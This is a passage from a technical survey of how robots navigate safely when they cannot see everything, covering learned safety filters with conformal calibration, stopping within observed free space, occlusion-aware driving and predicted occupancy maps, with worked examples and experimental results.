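Since consecutive moments of a drive aren't independent, ACoFi sets this threshold with adaptive conformal inference, which updates its setting after every step. It keeps a limit $q_t$, chosen so that a share $\alpha_t$ of past scores are above it. If the new score exceeds the limit, the step is a miss and $\text{err}_t=1$; otherwise $\text{err}_t=0$. The share then changes according to

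$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

With a target miss rate of $\alpha=0.2$ and a step size of $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which raises the limit. Each step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, which lowers the limit. The changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

If $\alpha_t$ starts at $\alpha$, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from the target by at most

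$$r_T=\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}=\frac{17}{T}$$

for these settings. After 1,000 steps the share is therefore between 18.3% and 21.7%. During the first 21 steps the bound says nothing, since 20% plus $17/21$ is more than 100%.

This guarantee holds for any data, even if conditions change suddenly, because the update rule makes $q_t$ infinite after enough misses, and the next step then can't be a miss. The guarantee would hold even if the values were meaningless, so it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

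Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach as many goals as possible among obstacles. They averaged the results over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| | Steps with a negative $V$ | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 20% target | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, 10% target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

ACoFi did much better than the fixed threshold, but the comparison counted a step as "unsafe" when the learned $V$ was negative, not when there was a collision. The experiment therefore shows that the filter kept its own estimate high. Every filter also cut the number of goals by about four-fifths or more. Huriot and colleagues say that their method only decides when to switch to the fallback policy and doesn't certify that policy as safe.

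### Measuring the world model's error directly

ACoFi's two value estimates both depend on the same world model, so they can agree and both be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, instead compare the model's prediction with what the sensors then record. At each step the world model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$. When the next camera image arrives, the encoder computes a latent state $z_t$ from it, and the error is the distance between the two:

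$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert_2.$$

Adaptive conformal inference turns the record of past errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$. The filter then considers every latent state within that radius of the next prediction, up to a maximum $q_{\max}$, and uses the lowest value it finds:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{z}\,V(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert_2\le\min(q_{t+1},q_{\max}).$$

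The switching rule stays the same, with $\bar V$ in place of $V$. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.5. After accurate predictions the radius is small, and the worst state within it might have a value of 0.4, so the agent's action goes ahead. Large errors increase the radius, and the worst state might then have a value of −0.1, so the fallback takes over.

The maximum radius comes from recorded runs and keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to no physical scene. The filter starts with this maximum, so it is most conservative before any evidence arrives. It searches for the worst state by stepping repeatedly toward lower values, which is fast but can miss the true minimum.

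Cao and Bansal first tried the method on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. One part of the track was slippery and made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training drives. In the run they describe in detail, the car entered the slippery part at step 10.

| Filter | Source of extra caution | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | None | Collision |
| UNISafe | Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision |
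| ACoFi | Fall in the value estimate | Score stayed at zero for several steps, then collision |
| Cao and Bansal | Gap between predicted and observed latent states | Error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away |

The ensemble's predictions agreed just as closely inside the slippery area as outside it. *Biased Dreams* warned about this kind of confident error, but here it was caused by a change in the world rather than drift in an imagined sequence. ACoFi's score stayed at zero because the revised value was at least as high as the first estimate, so according to these values the car was becoming safer.

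Cao and Bansal next tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had trained on 3,000 recorded attempts, 1,286 of them failures. Under familiar conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters'. They then disturbed the model by changing the time step it assumed or by delaying its camera images by up to four steps. Under these disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original latent filter.

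UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these disturbed conditions but left many tasks unfinished, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the task policy was not trained to resume after an interruption. They argue that a failure is irreversible, while an unfinished task leaves the robot intact and able to continue. That holds for tasks with a globe or a vase, where UNISafe's result is arguably the better one, but a robot that stalls inside a burning building may be destroyed before it can continue.

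The hardware test used an arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under each of three conditions: ordinary throws, sudden forceful throws, and camera images delayed by ten steps (two-thirds of a second). Testing four filters this way took 480 runs. They counted the failures each filter prevented and the successes it preserved.

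All four filters prevented many of the ordinary failures. With forceful throws, Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still worked well, while the other two prevented few failures. With delayed images, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. This is good evidence that measured prediction errors can reveal problems that other signals miss, though each condition had only 20 replays, so one prevented failure changes the rate by five percentage points. The replays also fixed the agent's actions in advance, so they couldn't test how a task policy would respond to repeated interruptions. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but well within the 67 milliseconds available.

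### What the coverage theorem promises

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about how often the error exceeds the radius. The radius $\bar q_t$ is the smaller of $q_t$ and $q_{\max}$, so an error can exceed it only by exceeding one of those two. Adaptive conformal inference limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds $q_t$ to $\alpha+r_T$. The recorded runs limit the share on which it exceeds $q_{\max}$ to $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. If $M$ is the share of steps on which the error exceeds $\bar q_t$, adding the two limits gives

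$$P\big(M>\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\alpha+r_T\big)\le\alpha_{\text{cal}}.$$

The tomato experiment used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.25$. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, $T=150$ and $r_T\approx0.11$. The theorem then implies at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than about 56% of steps. The settings for the simulated arm were stricter, but the limit for a 100-step run is still 47%, with a probability of at least 95%.

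These are worst-case limits, and actual performance may be much better. They are also averages over a run, so the theorem would still hold if every miss fell in the two seconds before a collision. The theorem limits prediction errors and doesn't limit the probability of a collision. Even when the true latent state is inside the radius, the filter evaluates it with a $V$ that came from the fallible world model, then relies on a fallback policy that came from the same model. Cao and Bansal state that their method offers no formal safety guarantee.

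The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. The filter can break that assumption by intervening, because its recovery movements may not appear in the recordings.

### Hazards that never reach the latent state

Every filter in this section works from a latent state, so it can't react to anything the encoder has left out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found this in a simulated maze where a planner had to steer a ball around a block. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's latent state barely changed when the block moved. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the proposed action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other, but the filter gave the same output for both.

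The filter was calibrated to accept no more than about 2% of dangerous actions. It accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those where the danger came from the block. The overall rate stayed low because most of the danger came from walls. A hospital robot could likewise meet a 2% limit overall while failing to detect a much larger share of the beds behind corners.

A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced the 15.3% to 2.9%. Its filter also refused about half as many safe actions, and the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals instead of 39%. Adding the same labels to the world model's training helped much less.

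The finding also exposes a weakness in Cao and Bansal's method. If the encoder leaves out the block, the predicted and observed latent states can match perfectly while the ball rolls toward it. Their encoder also receives the predicted state along with each new image. When smoke obscures the image, the "observed" state may therefore stay close to the prediction, and the measured error could be small even though the robot has little new information about its surroundings.

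A better encoder can recover only what the camera recorded. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle. The camera couldn't show whether the bottle was empty or full of rice until rice fell out. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a camera-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so for only one movement.

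They then calibrated both filters to allow about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill, and tested each with 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

| | Full bottle, movement allowed | Empty bottle, movement allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

With the camera alone, calibration made the filter more cautious but didn't help it distinguish full bottles from empty ones. It allowed 7 movements with full bottles and 9 with empty ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This is the result we would expect from the argument about two identical-looking buildings. Adding the touch sensor let the robot pour from empty bottles far more often at the same rate of spills, and a ceiling camera or a mirror could help a robot at a corner in the same way.

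Mootz and colleagues prove a related limit for filters that sort similar situations and actions into groups and make one decision for each group. To accept no dangerous action in its data, such a filter must refuse every safe action that shares a group with a dangerous one. For the 1,000 identical-looking doorways in the previous section, it would have to stop the agent at all 950 clear ones to avoid the 50 beds.

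Kim and colleagues also found that training a world model to predict infrared images can improve a robot's response to overheating, even if the robot receives only colour images during the test. Their arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained only on colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With the world model trained on infrared images as well, the filter lifted the pan in all 20. The robot still couldn't measure the temperature, however, and it lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary.

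### When the error arrives

These experiments used robot arms at tables, simulated cars and a ball in a maze. None tested a robot in a room it hadn't seen, and most of the hazards were in view or developed over several steps. The slippery car's error, for example, appeared while there was still time to steer away.

At the hospital corner, the robot can't detect its prediction error until the bed comes into view. Until then it drives along a corridor it can see and its predictions are accurate, so the radius in Cao and Bansal's method shrinks. The method's filter could therefore be least cautious just as the robot reaches the blind corner.

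Suppose the robot turns the corner at 1.5 metres per second and the bed comes into view half a metre ahead. If the filter reacts within one step, a fifteenth of a second, the robot has already covered 10 centimetres. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 75 centimetres to stop but has only 40. It therefore hits the bed at about 1 metre per second, even though the filter detected the error correctly and reacted almost at once.

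Observed errors can still improve later decisions. If the robot records its errors at corners separately, so that long stretches of easy driving don't dilute them, a week with more blocked corridors than predicted will raise its estimate of the chance that the next corridor is blocked. But it has to choose its speed for each corner before it can check its prediction there.

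## Keeping a safe stop inside observed space

A robot approaching a blind corner can choose a speed that still lets it stop in time. The standard rule for planners that work from maps and equations of motion is that the robot must always be able to stop, or follow some other backup path, entirely within space that its sensors have observed to be free. The planner keeps the backup path out of unseen regions because they could contain a wall.

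Under this rule, the robot doesn't need to know which of the two identical-looking buildings it is in. It approaches both doorways slowly enough to stop for a bed, so a wrong prediction of an empty corridor doesn't cause a collision. But the rule slows the robot and, like the learned safety filters in the previous section, depends on assumptions that can fail.

### How fast the rule lets a robot go

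Suppose a robot moves at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to react and then slows at a constant rate $a$. It covers a distance $vt$ before it starts braking. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. To stop within a distance $d$ of observed free space, the robot needs

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le -at+\sqrt{a^2t^2+2ad}.$$

*LOONG* (2026), a paper on fast drone flight, puts the typical detection range of visual sensing at less than 5 metres. With 5 metres of observed free space, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², a drone can fly at up to about 4.9 m/s and still stop within that space.

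If a generative model predicts that the next 5 metres are also free, and the robot treats them as observed, its speed limit rises to about 7.2 m/s. If there is a wall 5 metres away, the robot travels 1.4 metres before it starts braking, which leaves 3.6 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s, faster than the rule would have let it travel using observed space alone.

When the robot reaches the wall, it is still braking and needs another $e$ metres to stop, where $e$ is the length of free space that doesn't exist. It therefore hits the wall at $\sqrt{2ae}$, where $a$ is its braking deceleration. Here that is $\sqrt{2\times3\times5}\approx5.5$ m/s. Because of the square root, the impact speed falls more slowly than $e$, so half a metre of false free space still leads to an impact at 1.7 m/s, and 10 centimetres leads to one at about 0.8 m/s.

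The hospital robot in the previous section had half a metre of visible floor when it turned the corner at 1.5 m/s and hit the bed. Given its braking and reaction time, it could stop within that distance only at speeds up to about 1.1 m/s. Slowing by a quarter before the turn would have prevented the collision.

### When it is too late to avoid a collision

In the previous section, a negative $V$ meant that the robot could no longer avoid failure. Fraichard and Asama named this situation in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). In an inevitable collision state, the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does. Here the planner can calculate such states from a map and the robot's braking ability, without a learned model.

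*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, shows that the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable grows with the square of the speed. It also distinguishes colliding from being trapped. A car that can't reverse may drive into a dead-end alley and stop safely at the end, but then it can't get out. A rule that only requires a safe stop wouldn't prevent this.

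A planner can't calculate which states lead to a collision with something it hasn't seen. *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Elhafsi, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts entering unobserved space as a collision, even though its planner also uses map predictions to choose a route.

*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) allows backups other than a stop. It defines a backup set as a group of safe states in which some controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely. This could be a single point for a drone that can hover, or a circle through air it has already observed to be clear for a fixed-wing aircraft. Each plan consists of a proposed path, a time to leave it, and a backup path to follow afterward.

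### A fast path with a backup

Many planners have followed the rule by planning only in known free space and ending every plan with a stop. Tordesillas, Lopez and How (2019) argue in *FASTER* that this makes drones unnecessarily slow. These planners limit the drone's speed by planning to brake at the end of each short path, although the rule requires only that the drone be able to stop.

The drone's planner calculates two paths at every step. The fast path leads toward the goal and may cross unknown space, which the planner treats as free. The planner finds where this path first enters unknown space, then works back along it to the last point from which the drone can still brake in time. The backup path starts there, stays in known free space and ends in a stop, even if it has to turn away from the goal.

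The drone flies the first part of the fast path while its camera maps more of the surroundings and the planner calculates a new pair of paths. If the planner finds no valid pair in time, the drone continues onto the backup path and stops. It never flies into unknown space, so the guess that this space is free affects its route and speed but can't by itself cause a collision. A generated view could replace that guess.

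The extended version of *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) proves that the drone always has a collision-free path to follow, assuming that the map has no errors and the world is static. The first path the drone commits to is collision-free. At each later step, it either switches to a new path that has passed the same checks or keeps the old one, which is still collision-free because nothing has moved.

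In a simulated turn around a corner, the drone started at 4.8 m/s and reached 6.02 m/s on the part of the path it would actually fly. A planner restricted to known space reached 5.06 m/s. In ten simulated forests, the average flight took 29.2 seconds, compared with 61.2 seconds for the team's earlier planner, which stayed in known space but also differed in other ways. Real drones reached 3.6 m/s in the 2019 experiments and 7.8 m/s in 2020. In the 2020 flights, an external motion-capture system helped track the drones' positions, which removed a source of map errors that a drone in a collapsed building would face.

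The team also tested what happened without the backup path, using a simulated obstacle just behind a corner.

| Maximum speed | Runs without a crash, with backup | Runs without a crash, no backup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 m/s | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

This is good evidence that the backup path matters at high speed, but there are too few runs to show how rare crashes are. Even taken together, fifteen runs without a crash are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The case for a much lower rate depends on the proof, and therefore on whether its assumptions hold.

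More recent drones have flown much faster with the same approach. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) describes SUPER, which maps its surroundings with a laser scanner and also calculates a safe path and a faster one. It exceeded 20 m/s in real flights, and its failure rate was 35.9 times lower than that of the compared methods. The laser scanner's longer range makes this speed possible because the drone can observe more free space in which to stop.

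### Hidden things that move

Unlike a parked bed, a person hidden behind a corner may walk out. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) treats every unseen point as a possible moving object with a known maximum speed. The space the robot can count on being free therefore shrinks from its edges over time. If people may walk at 1.5 m/s, a clear distance of 5 metres disappears in 3.3 seconds.

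We can add this to the speed limit. The robot takes $t+v/a$ seconds to stop, and in that time an object with a maximum speed of $w$ can cover $w(t+v/a)$. To be at rest before the object reaches it, the robot needs

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}+w\Big(t+\frac{v}{a}\Big)\le d.$$

| Robot | Hidden object is still | Hidden person walks at 1.5 m/s | Hidden person runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with 5 metres of clear space | 4.9 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 2.7 m/s |
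| Hospital robot with half a metre | 1.1 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

The hospital robot can pass a blind corner at a walking pace if it only has to stop for beds, but it has to move very slowly if it must be at rest before a walking patient reaches it. This slowdown made generated views attractive in the first place.

Even keeping a safe stop inside observed space guarantees only that the robot won't be moving if there is a collision. Bouraine and colleagues call this passive motion safety. They settle for it because no one can guarantee that a robot with a limited view will never be hit. If every moving thing followed the same rule, there would be no collisions, but a patient looking at a phone may still walk into a stationary robot.

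Stopping can also leave the robot exposed. *SPOT* (2026) is a planner for drones among moving obstacles. When a drone is hovering while it waits for a clear path, the planner looks for a safe place away from the obstacles, flies the drone there and then starts planning again.

### The worst car behind the container

Automated-driving researchers use similar reasoning. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) assumes a hidden vehicle at every edge of the car's view from which one could reach the car's route. Unlike an imagined view, which usually shows what is likely to be there, this method considers the worst that could be there.

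The hidden vehicle can be anywhere along the edge of view, moving at any speed from zero to 10% above the speed limit and in a direction up to 22.5 degrees off the lane's. The software calculates an area that contains every place the vehicle could reach in the next 2.25 seconds. It then checks whether the car can continue for another tenth of a second and still reach a safe state without entering that area. If not, the car slows down until its plan passes the check, or follows the last safe plan it found.

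In one simulation, a car with a desired speed of 9 m/s approached a main road, and a large container hid the traffic from one side until about 2 metres before the merge. With a planner that considered only visible vehicles, the car didn't slow down until it detected another car after 2.1 seconds. It then braked as hard as it could, but too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With a planner that also allowed for a hidden vehicle, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. If the main road was empty, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to merge.

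Orzechowski and colleagues tested three scenarios and assumed perfect perception with a range of 50 metres. Their method deliberately excludes hidden vehicles that don't have right of way or are travelling far above the speed limit, partly because an accident with one wouldn't be the automated car's fault. Passengers could be just as badly hurt in such an accident, even if the exclusion may make sense for assigning blame. The method also considers only mapped lanes, so it wouldn't account for a child running out between parked cars.

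Stopping isn't always safe in traffic either. Orzechowski and colleagues point out that a car merging into or crossing another lane needs a large enough gap, since a full stop could leave it in the path of other vehicles.

Some of the lost speed is avoidable. In another scenario, a passing vehicle blocked the car's view of a lane that had been partly visible a moment earlier. The method ignored the earlier view and assumed that another vehicle could be anywhere along the edge. Orzechowski and colleagues propose keeping track of hidden areas over time. Suppose the car saw 40 metres of empty lane one second ago. If other vehicles travel at no more than 15.4 m/s, one can have entered only the first 15.4 metres, so the remaining 24.6 metres must still be empty. This recovers speed using only past measurements and a maximum speed, without guessing what is likely.

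### When caution stops the robot

The rule can also lengthen routes. Tordesillas and colleagues compared results for two versions of a path-planning method in the ten simulated forests. Both reached the goal in nine forests, but the average flight was 105 metres for the version that treated unknown space as free and 156 metres for the version that treated it as occupied. FASTER reached all ten goals with an average flight of 78 metres.

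*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes an aircraft that repeatedly flew toward its goal and turned back when it could no longer guarantee a return to a known landmark within its budget. It mapped a little more space on each trip and eventually reached the goal. The repeated trips are acceptable for a survey flight with plenty of fuel, but a robot looking for a casualty may not have time for them.

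Under the formula for hidden people, no speed is low enough if the clear distance is shorter than $wt$, so the robot can't move at all. Suppose a robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and has half a metre of clear floor. If someone might run out at 3 m/s, that person could cover 60 centimetres before the robot began to brake, so the robot would have to wait even if nobody was there.

*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) shows that a robot can also freeze because it overestimates the risk of a collision. The paper compared several ways of estimating the chance of hitting an obstacle, and rejected any action with an estimate above 1%. Some earlier methods used upper bounds so far above the true risk that every available action failed the test and the robot stopped. A more accurate estimate let it curve past the obstacle.

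### Errors in space the robot has seen

The rule also depends on the robot's brakes. Suppose the robot with 5 metres of free space is travelling at its limit of 4.9 m/s, but a wet floor reduces its braking from 3 m/s² to 2 m/s². It needs about 7 metres to stop, so it hits a wall 5 metres away at about 2.8 m/s. Designers can allow for this by assuming weaker braking, which lowers the speed limit further.

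Maps can be wrong too, especially when the robot has no sensor that measures distance. An ordinary camera records only colour, so a model must predict how far away each point is. This prediction is better evidence than a generated view of a hidden corridor, because light from the real surface reached the camera. But if the robot treats the prediction as an exact measurement, its map of observed space will include the model's errors.

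Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measured how much this matters by taking two systems that search simulated homes for objects and replacing their depth sensor readings with predictions from a model called Depth Anything 3. The predicted distances were off by about 10% on average. The last column of the table shows the results after Huang and colleagues changed how the systems updated their maps and chose where to go.

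| Percentage of successful searches | Depth sensor | Predicted depth | Predicted depth, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 68.2 | 10.8 | 61.7 |
| L3MVN | 63.2 | 29.2 | 59.1 |

VLFM failed mainly because it got stuck. Each view placed walls and furniture in slightly different positions, and the map kept all of them, so the obstacles thickened until they closed the gaps between them. In 108 of 120 searches that Huang and colleagues examined closely, the map completely enclosed the robot in false obstacles. This never happened with sensor readings from the same positions. Once enclosed, the robot couldn't collect the new views that would have corrected the map.

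These errors make a robot freeze, but errors in the other direction could make it crash. If a wall 4.5 metres away appears to be 5 metres away, the robot has half a metre less room to stop than it estimates. If it is travelling at the 4.9 m/s limit, it will still be moving at 1.7 m/s when it hits the wall.

Looking again from a slightly different position doesn't help much. When Huang and colleagues compared views of the same object from positions 18 to 50 centimetres apart, the errors had a correlation of 0.87. Averaging two such views removed only 3% of the error, compared with 29% if the errors had been independent. Moving closer to the object helped more. The typical error fell from 18 centimetres at about 4 metres to 4 centimetres within a metre. But by the time a fast robot gets that accuracy, it is too close to stop.

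To correct the map, the robot soon erases a recorded obstacle if it now sees free space there. It also keeps moving to new viewpoints inside mapped space when it has no unexplored edge to visit. With both changes, VLFM recovered most of its lost performance.

But the new map also erased about 11% of the cells that contained real obstacles, while VLFM's original map erased none. Each cell is 5 centimetres wide, so a wall or a bed would usually still leave many cells in the map, though a thin table leg might not. The main results are success rates and path lengths, which don't show how often the robot hit something. For a fast robot, the erased cells would be the more dangerous error, because the planner would treat them as observed free space and could run the backup path through a real obstacle.

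## Robots that predict the missing part of a map

The stopping rule treats everything beyond the edge of the map as a possible wall, but buildings are fairly regular. Corridors usually continue, and the rooms along them often repeat. Researchers have therefore trained networks to fill in the rest of a partial map, a task called map prediction. A predicted map has far less detail than an imagined view, but a planner can search it for routes without first interpreting a picture.

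### What each cell means

The usual map is an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. The network takes this grid and outputs the probability $p$ that each cell contains an obstacle. To train it, researchers take complete floor plans, hide the parts a robot wouldn't have seen, and compare the network's output with the truth. Zwecher, Iceland and colleagues (2022), in *Deep-Learning-Aided Path Planning and Map Construction for Expediting Indoor Mapping*, use the penalty

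$$-\sum_{\text{cells}}\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a wall and 0 for free space. Like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when $p$ matches the real frequency. If training succeeds, about one in twenty cells with $p=0.05$ will contain a wall.

Zwecher and colleagues then use a confidence setting $\delta$ to turn the probabilities back into three categories. A cell with occupancy probability $p$ counts as free if $p\le(1-\delta)/2$, as occupied if $p\ge(1+\delta)/2$, and otherwise as unknown. At $\delta=0.85$, the limits are 7.5% and 92.5%.

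The map needs an "unknown" category because the network has little evidence about cells far from any measurement. Its output there drifts toward the share of cells that are walls in a typical building. If that share is 10%, a system that labels every cell below 50% as free will mark the whole region as open floor. The 7.5% limit prevents this error, but it wouldn't in a building where walls fill only 5% of the cells.

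Probabilities for single cells also leave out how the cells are related. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a two-metre bed lies along a known stretch of the robot's path. With 5-centimetre cells, the bed would cover 40 cells of the path, each with $p=0.05$. Software that treats the cells as independent would calculate an 87% chance of a blocked path rather than 5%, since $1-0.95^{40}\approx0.87$.

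The opposite error is also possible. If the bed could be in any of ten equally likely places along a 20-metre corridor, each cell has $p=0.005$. Software that checks only the highest value finds 0.5%, which is below the hospital robot's 1% limit. But the chance that a bed is in the way is still 5%. Sampling whole maps avoids both errors, because each sample either contains the bed or doesn't. MapEx, one of the exploration methods that *WOLF* (2026) reviews, samples whole maps.

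The training data also limits what these networks can predict. *MapExRL* (2025), for example, uses floor plans of a Swedish university campus that show walls and doors. A network can learn from such plans that corridors usually continue, but not how often a bed blocks one.

### Ranking routes

A wrong prediction does the least harm when it affects only the order in which a robot tries its routes. The planner in *Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments* (Stein, Bradley and Roy, 2018) estimates what would happen if the robot went through each boundary between free and unseen space, such as an open doorway. It doesn't predict individual cells.

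*Learning Augmented, Multi-Robot Long-Horizon Navigation in Partially Mapped Environments* (2023) explains the method. For each boundary, a network estimates the chance $P_S$ that it leads to the goal, the remaining cost $R_S$ if it does, and the cost $R_E$ of exploring beyond it if it doesn't. With $D$ as the distance to the boundary, the expected cost is

$$Q=D+P_S R_S+(1-P_S)(R_E+Q_{\text{next}}),$$

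where $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the expected cost of trying the best remaining boundary after a failure.

Suppose doorway A is 5 metres away and has an estimated 80% chance of leading to the goal, which would be 20 metres beyond it. If A is a dead end, the robot travels another 15 metres before finding out, then 70 metres back and through doorway B to the goal. B is certain to lead there. The expected distance when trying A first is $5+0.8\times20+0.2\times(15+70)=38$ metres. Going straight to B takes 50 metres, so the robot tries A. If the real chance is only 30%, trying A first takes 70.5 metres on average, about 20 metres more than going straight to B.

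In simulated runs on real floor plans, Stein and colleagues' planner reduced the expected cost by 21% compared with an optimistic planner that assumes unknown space is free. *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction* (2023) notes that a robot using this method will eventually reach the goal if a route exists, even when the network's estimates are poor, because it keeps trying unexplored boundaries. This assumes the robot has enough battery to try them.

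The method doesn't consider how sharply a robot can turn or how quickly it can brake. Elhafsi and colleagues do. They plan a path all the way to the goal and split it where it leaves observed space. The known part must avoid all obstacles and end at zero speed. On the unknown part, the planner adds a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-p+\epsilon}$$

for each stretch of path, where $\epsilon$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero. A stretch with $p=0.5$ has about twice the penalty of one that is surely free, and a stretch with $p=0.9$ about ten times. Because the penalty is always finite, a false wall can't close off the only route to the goal.

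The robot drives only through space it has already observed and replans as it sees more. If it correctly predicts a turn, it can line up for it early. If the turn isn't there, the robot has taken a slightly worse path.

Elhafsi and colleagues trained their network on 75 random simulated mazes and tested the planner on 30 others. The planner's travel times were 7–8% above the optimum at every speed limit. A simple planner that headed for the boundary nearest the goal did worse, especially at higher speeds. Replacing the network's predictions with the true map brought no detectable improvement, so a more accurate network wouldn't have helped in these mazes.

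An earlier planner with hand-written rules for choosing boundaries did as well or slightly better, at 5% above the optimum for the lower speed limits. The new planner's main advantage was that it calculated each plan in about half a second, roughly 11 times faster. The mazes were also unusually easy to predict, since each had a single path and corridors of the same width.

### Choosing where to look

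A robot exploring a building has no fixed goal, so it needs to decide which boundary would reveal the most. *PIPE Planner* (2025) uses predicted maps to avoid overestimating how much the robot would see from each one. Without predicted walls, a planner may assume that the robot's sensors will reach far into unknown space, even if a wall would block the view after two metres.

*MapExRL* also looks for places where predictions are uncertain. It completes the map with three networks trained on different sets of floor plans and measures how much their predictions differ in each cell. Its planner uses the average predicted map and these differences to choose which boundary to visit next. If all three networks make the same wrong prediction, the robot may put off visiting a place that would have revealed a lot.

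*MAPLE* (2026) compares exploration using learned predictions, predictions that need no training, and no predictions, on ten campus floor plans and ten maps from real robots' sensor data. It finds that better map prediction alone doesn't necessarily make exploration more efficient. One likely reason is that most cells don't affect which boundary is best, so a network can predict thousands of them correctly without changing the robot's next move.

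The robot usually corrects errors in the predicted map when it sees the place itself. If the network predicts a large hall behind a door and the robot finds a cupboard, the trip is wasted, but the map now shows the cupboard. The planner still needs a separate rule for getting there safely. *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (2025) predicts three-dimensional maps behind obstacles and pursues exploration speed only where it doesn't compromise safety.

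### Counting a prediction as mapped space

Zwecher and colleagues go further and count confidently predicted cells as mapped, so the robot can finish without visiting them. They tested this in simulation on 100 floor plans from each of two collections, one they generated and a more varied one called HouseExpo. The table shows the results for their best planner. Time saved is relative to a robot that always went to the nearest boundary and mapped only what it observed.

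| Floor plans and share to be mapped | Time saved, observation only | Time saved, with prediction | Map accuracy ($F_1$), with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, 85% | 24% | 81% | 0.976 |
| HouseExpo, 85% | 21% | 66% | 0.948 |
| Generated, 98% | 9% | 74% | 0.998 |
| HouseExpo, 98% | 11% | 61% | 0.977 |

Most of the time saved probably comes from stopping early rather than from choosing better places to look. On the generated plans, a robot that used observation alone and picked boundaries at random took 45% longer than the baseline. With prediction, it took 69% less time while still choosing at random.

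The $F_1$ score combines missed walls and invented ones:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FN+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of wall cells marked correctly, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number invented. If the two errors are equally common, a score of 0.948 means that for every 1,000 real wall cells, the map misses 52 and invents 52. The simulated sensors made no mistakes, so all of these errors are in the predicted part. If the robot had measured half of the walls, the map would be missing about one in ten of the rest.

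A robot that visits a predicted region will correct its map, but the time saved here comes from skipping that visit, so any error stays in the finished map. A second robot that follows the stopping rule could then plan its safe stop in "free" space that no sensor ever measured. To prevent this, the map has to record which cells were predicted. Even a well-calibrated "free" cell may have up to a 7.5% chance of containing a wall at the 85% confidence setting, far above the hospital robot's 1% limit.

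Zwecher and colleagues report that the prediction-based planners failed when falsely predicted walls sealed the robot in, as the false obstacles in ERA did. The best planner had a success rate of 99% or higher, but the rate for random exploration fell to 92.2% in one test. They suggest that a simple fail-safe would solve the problem. They assumed that the robot always knew its exact position and the outline of the building, and they did not test a physical robot.

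### Setting the speed

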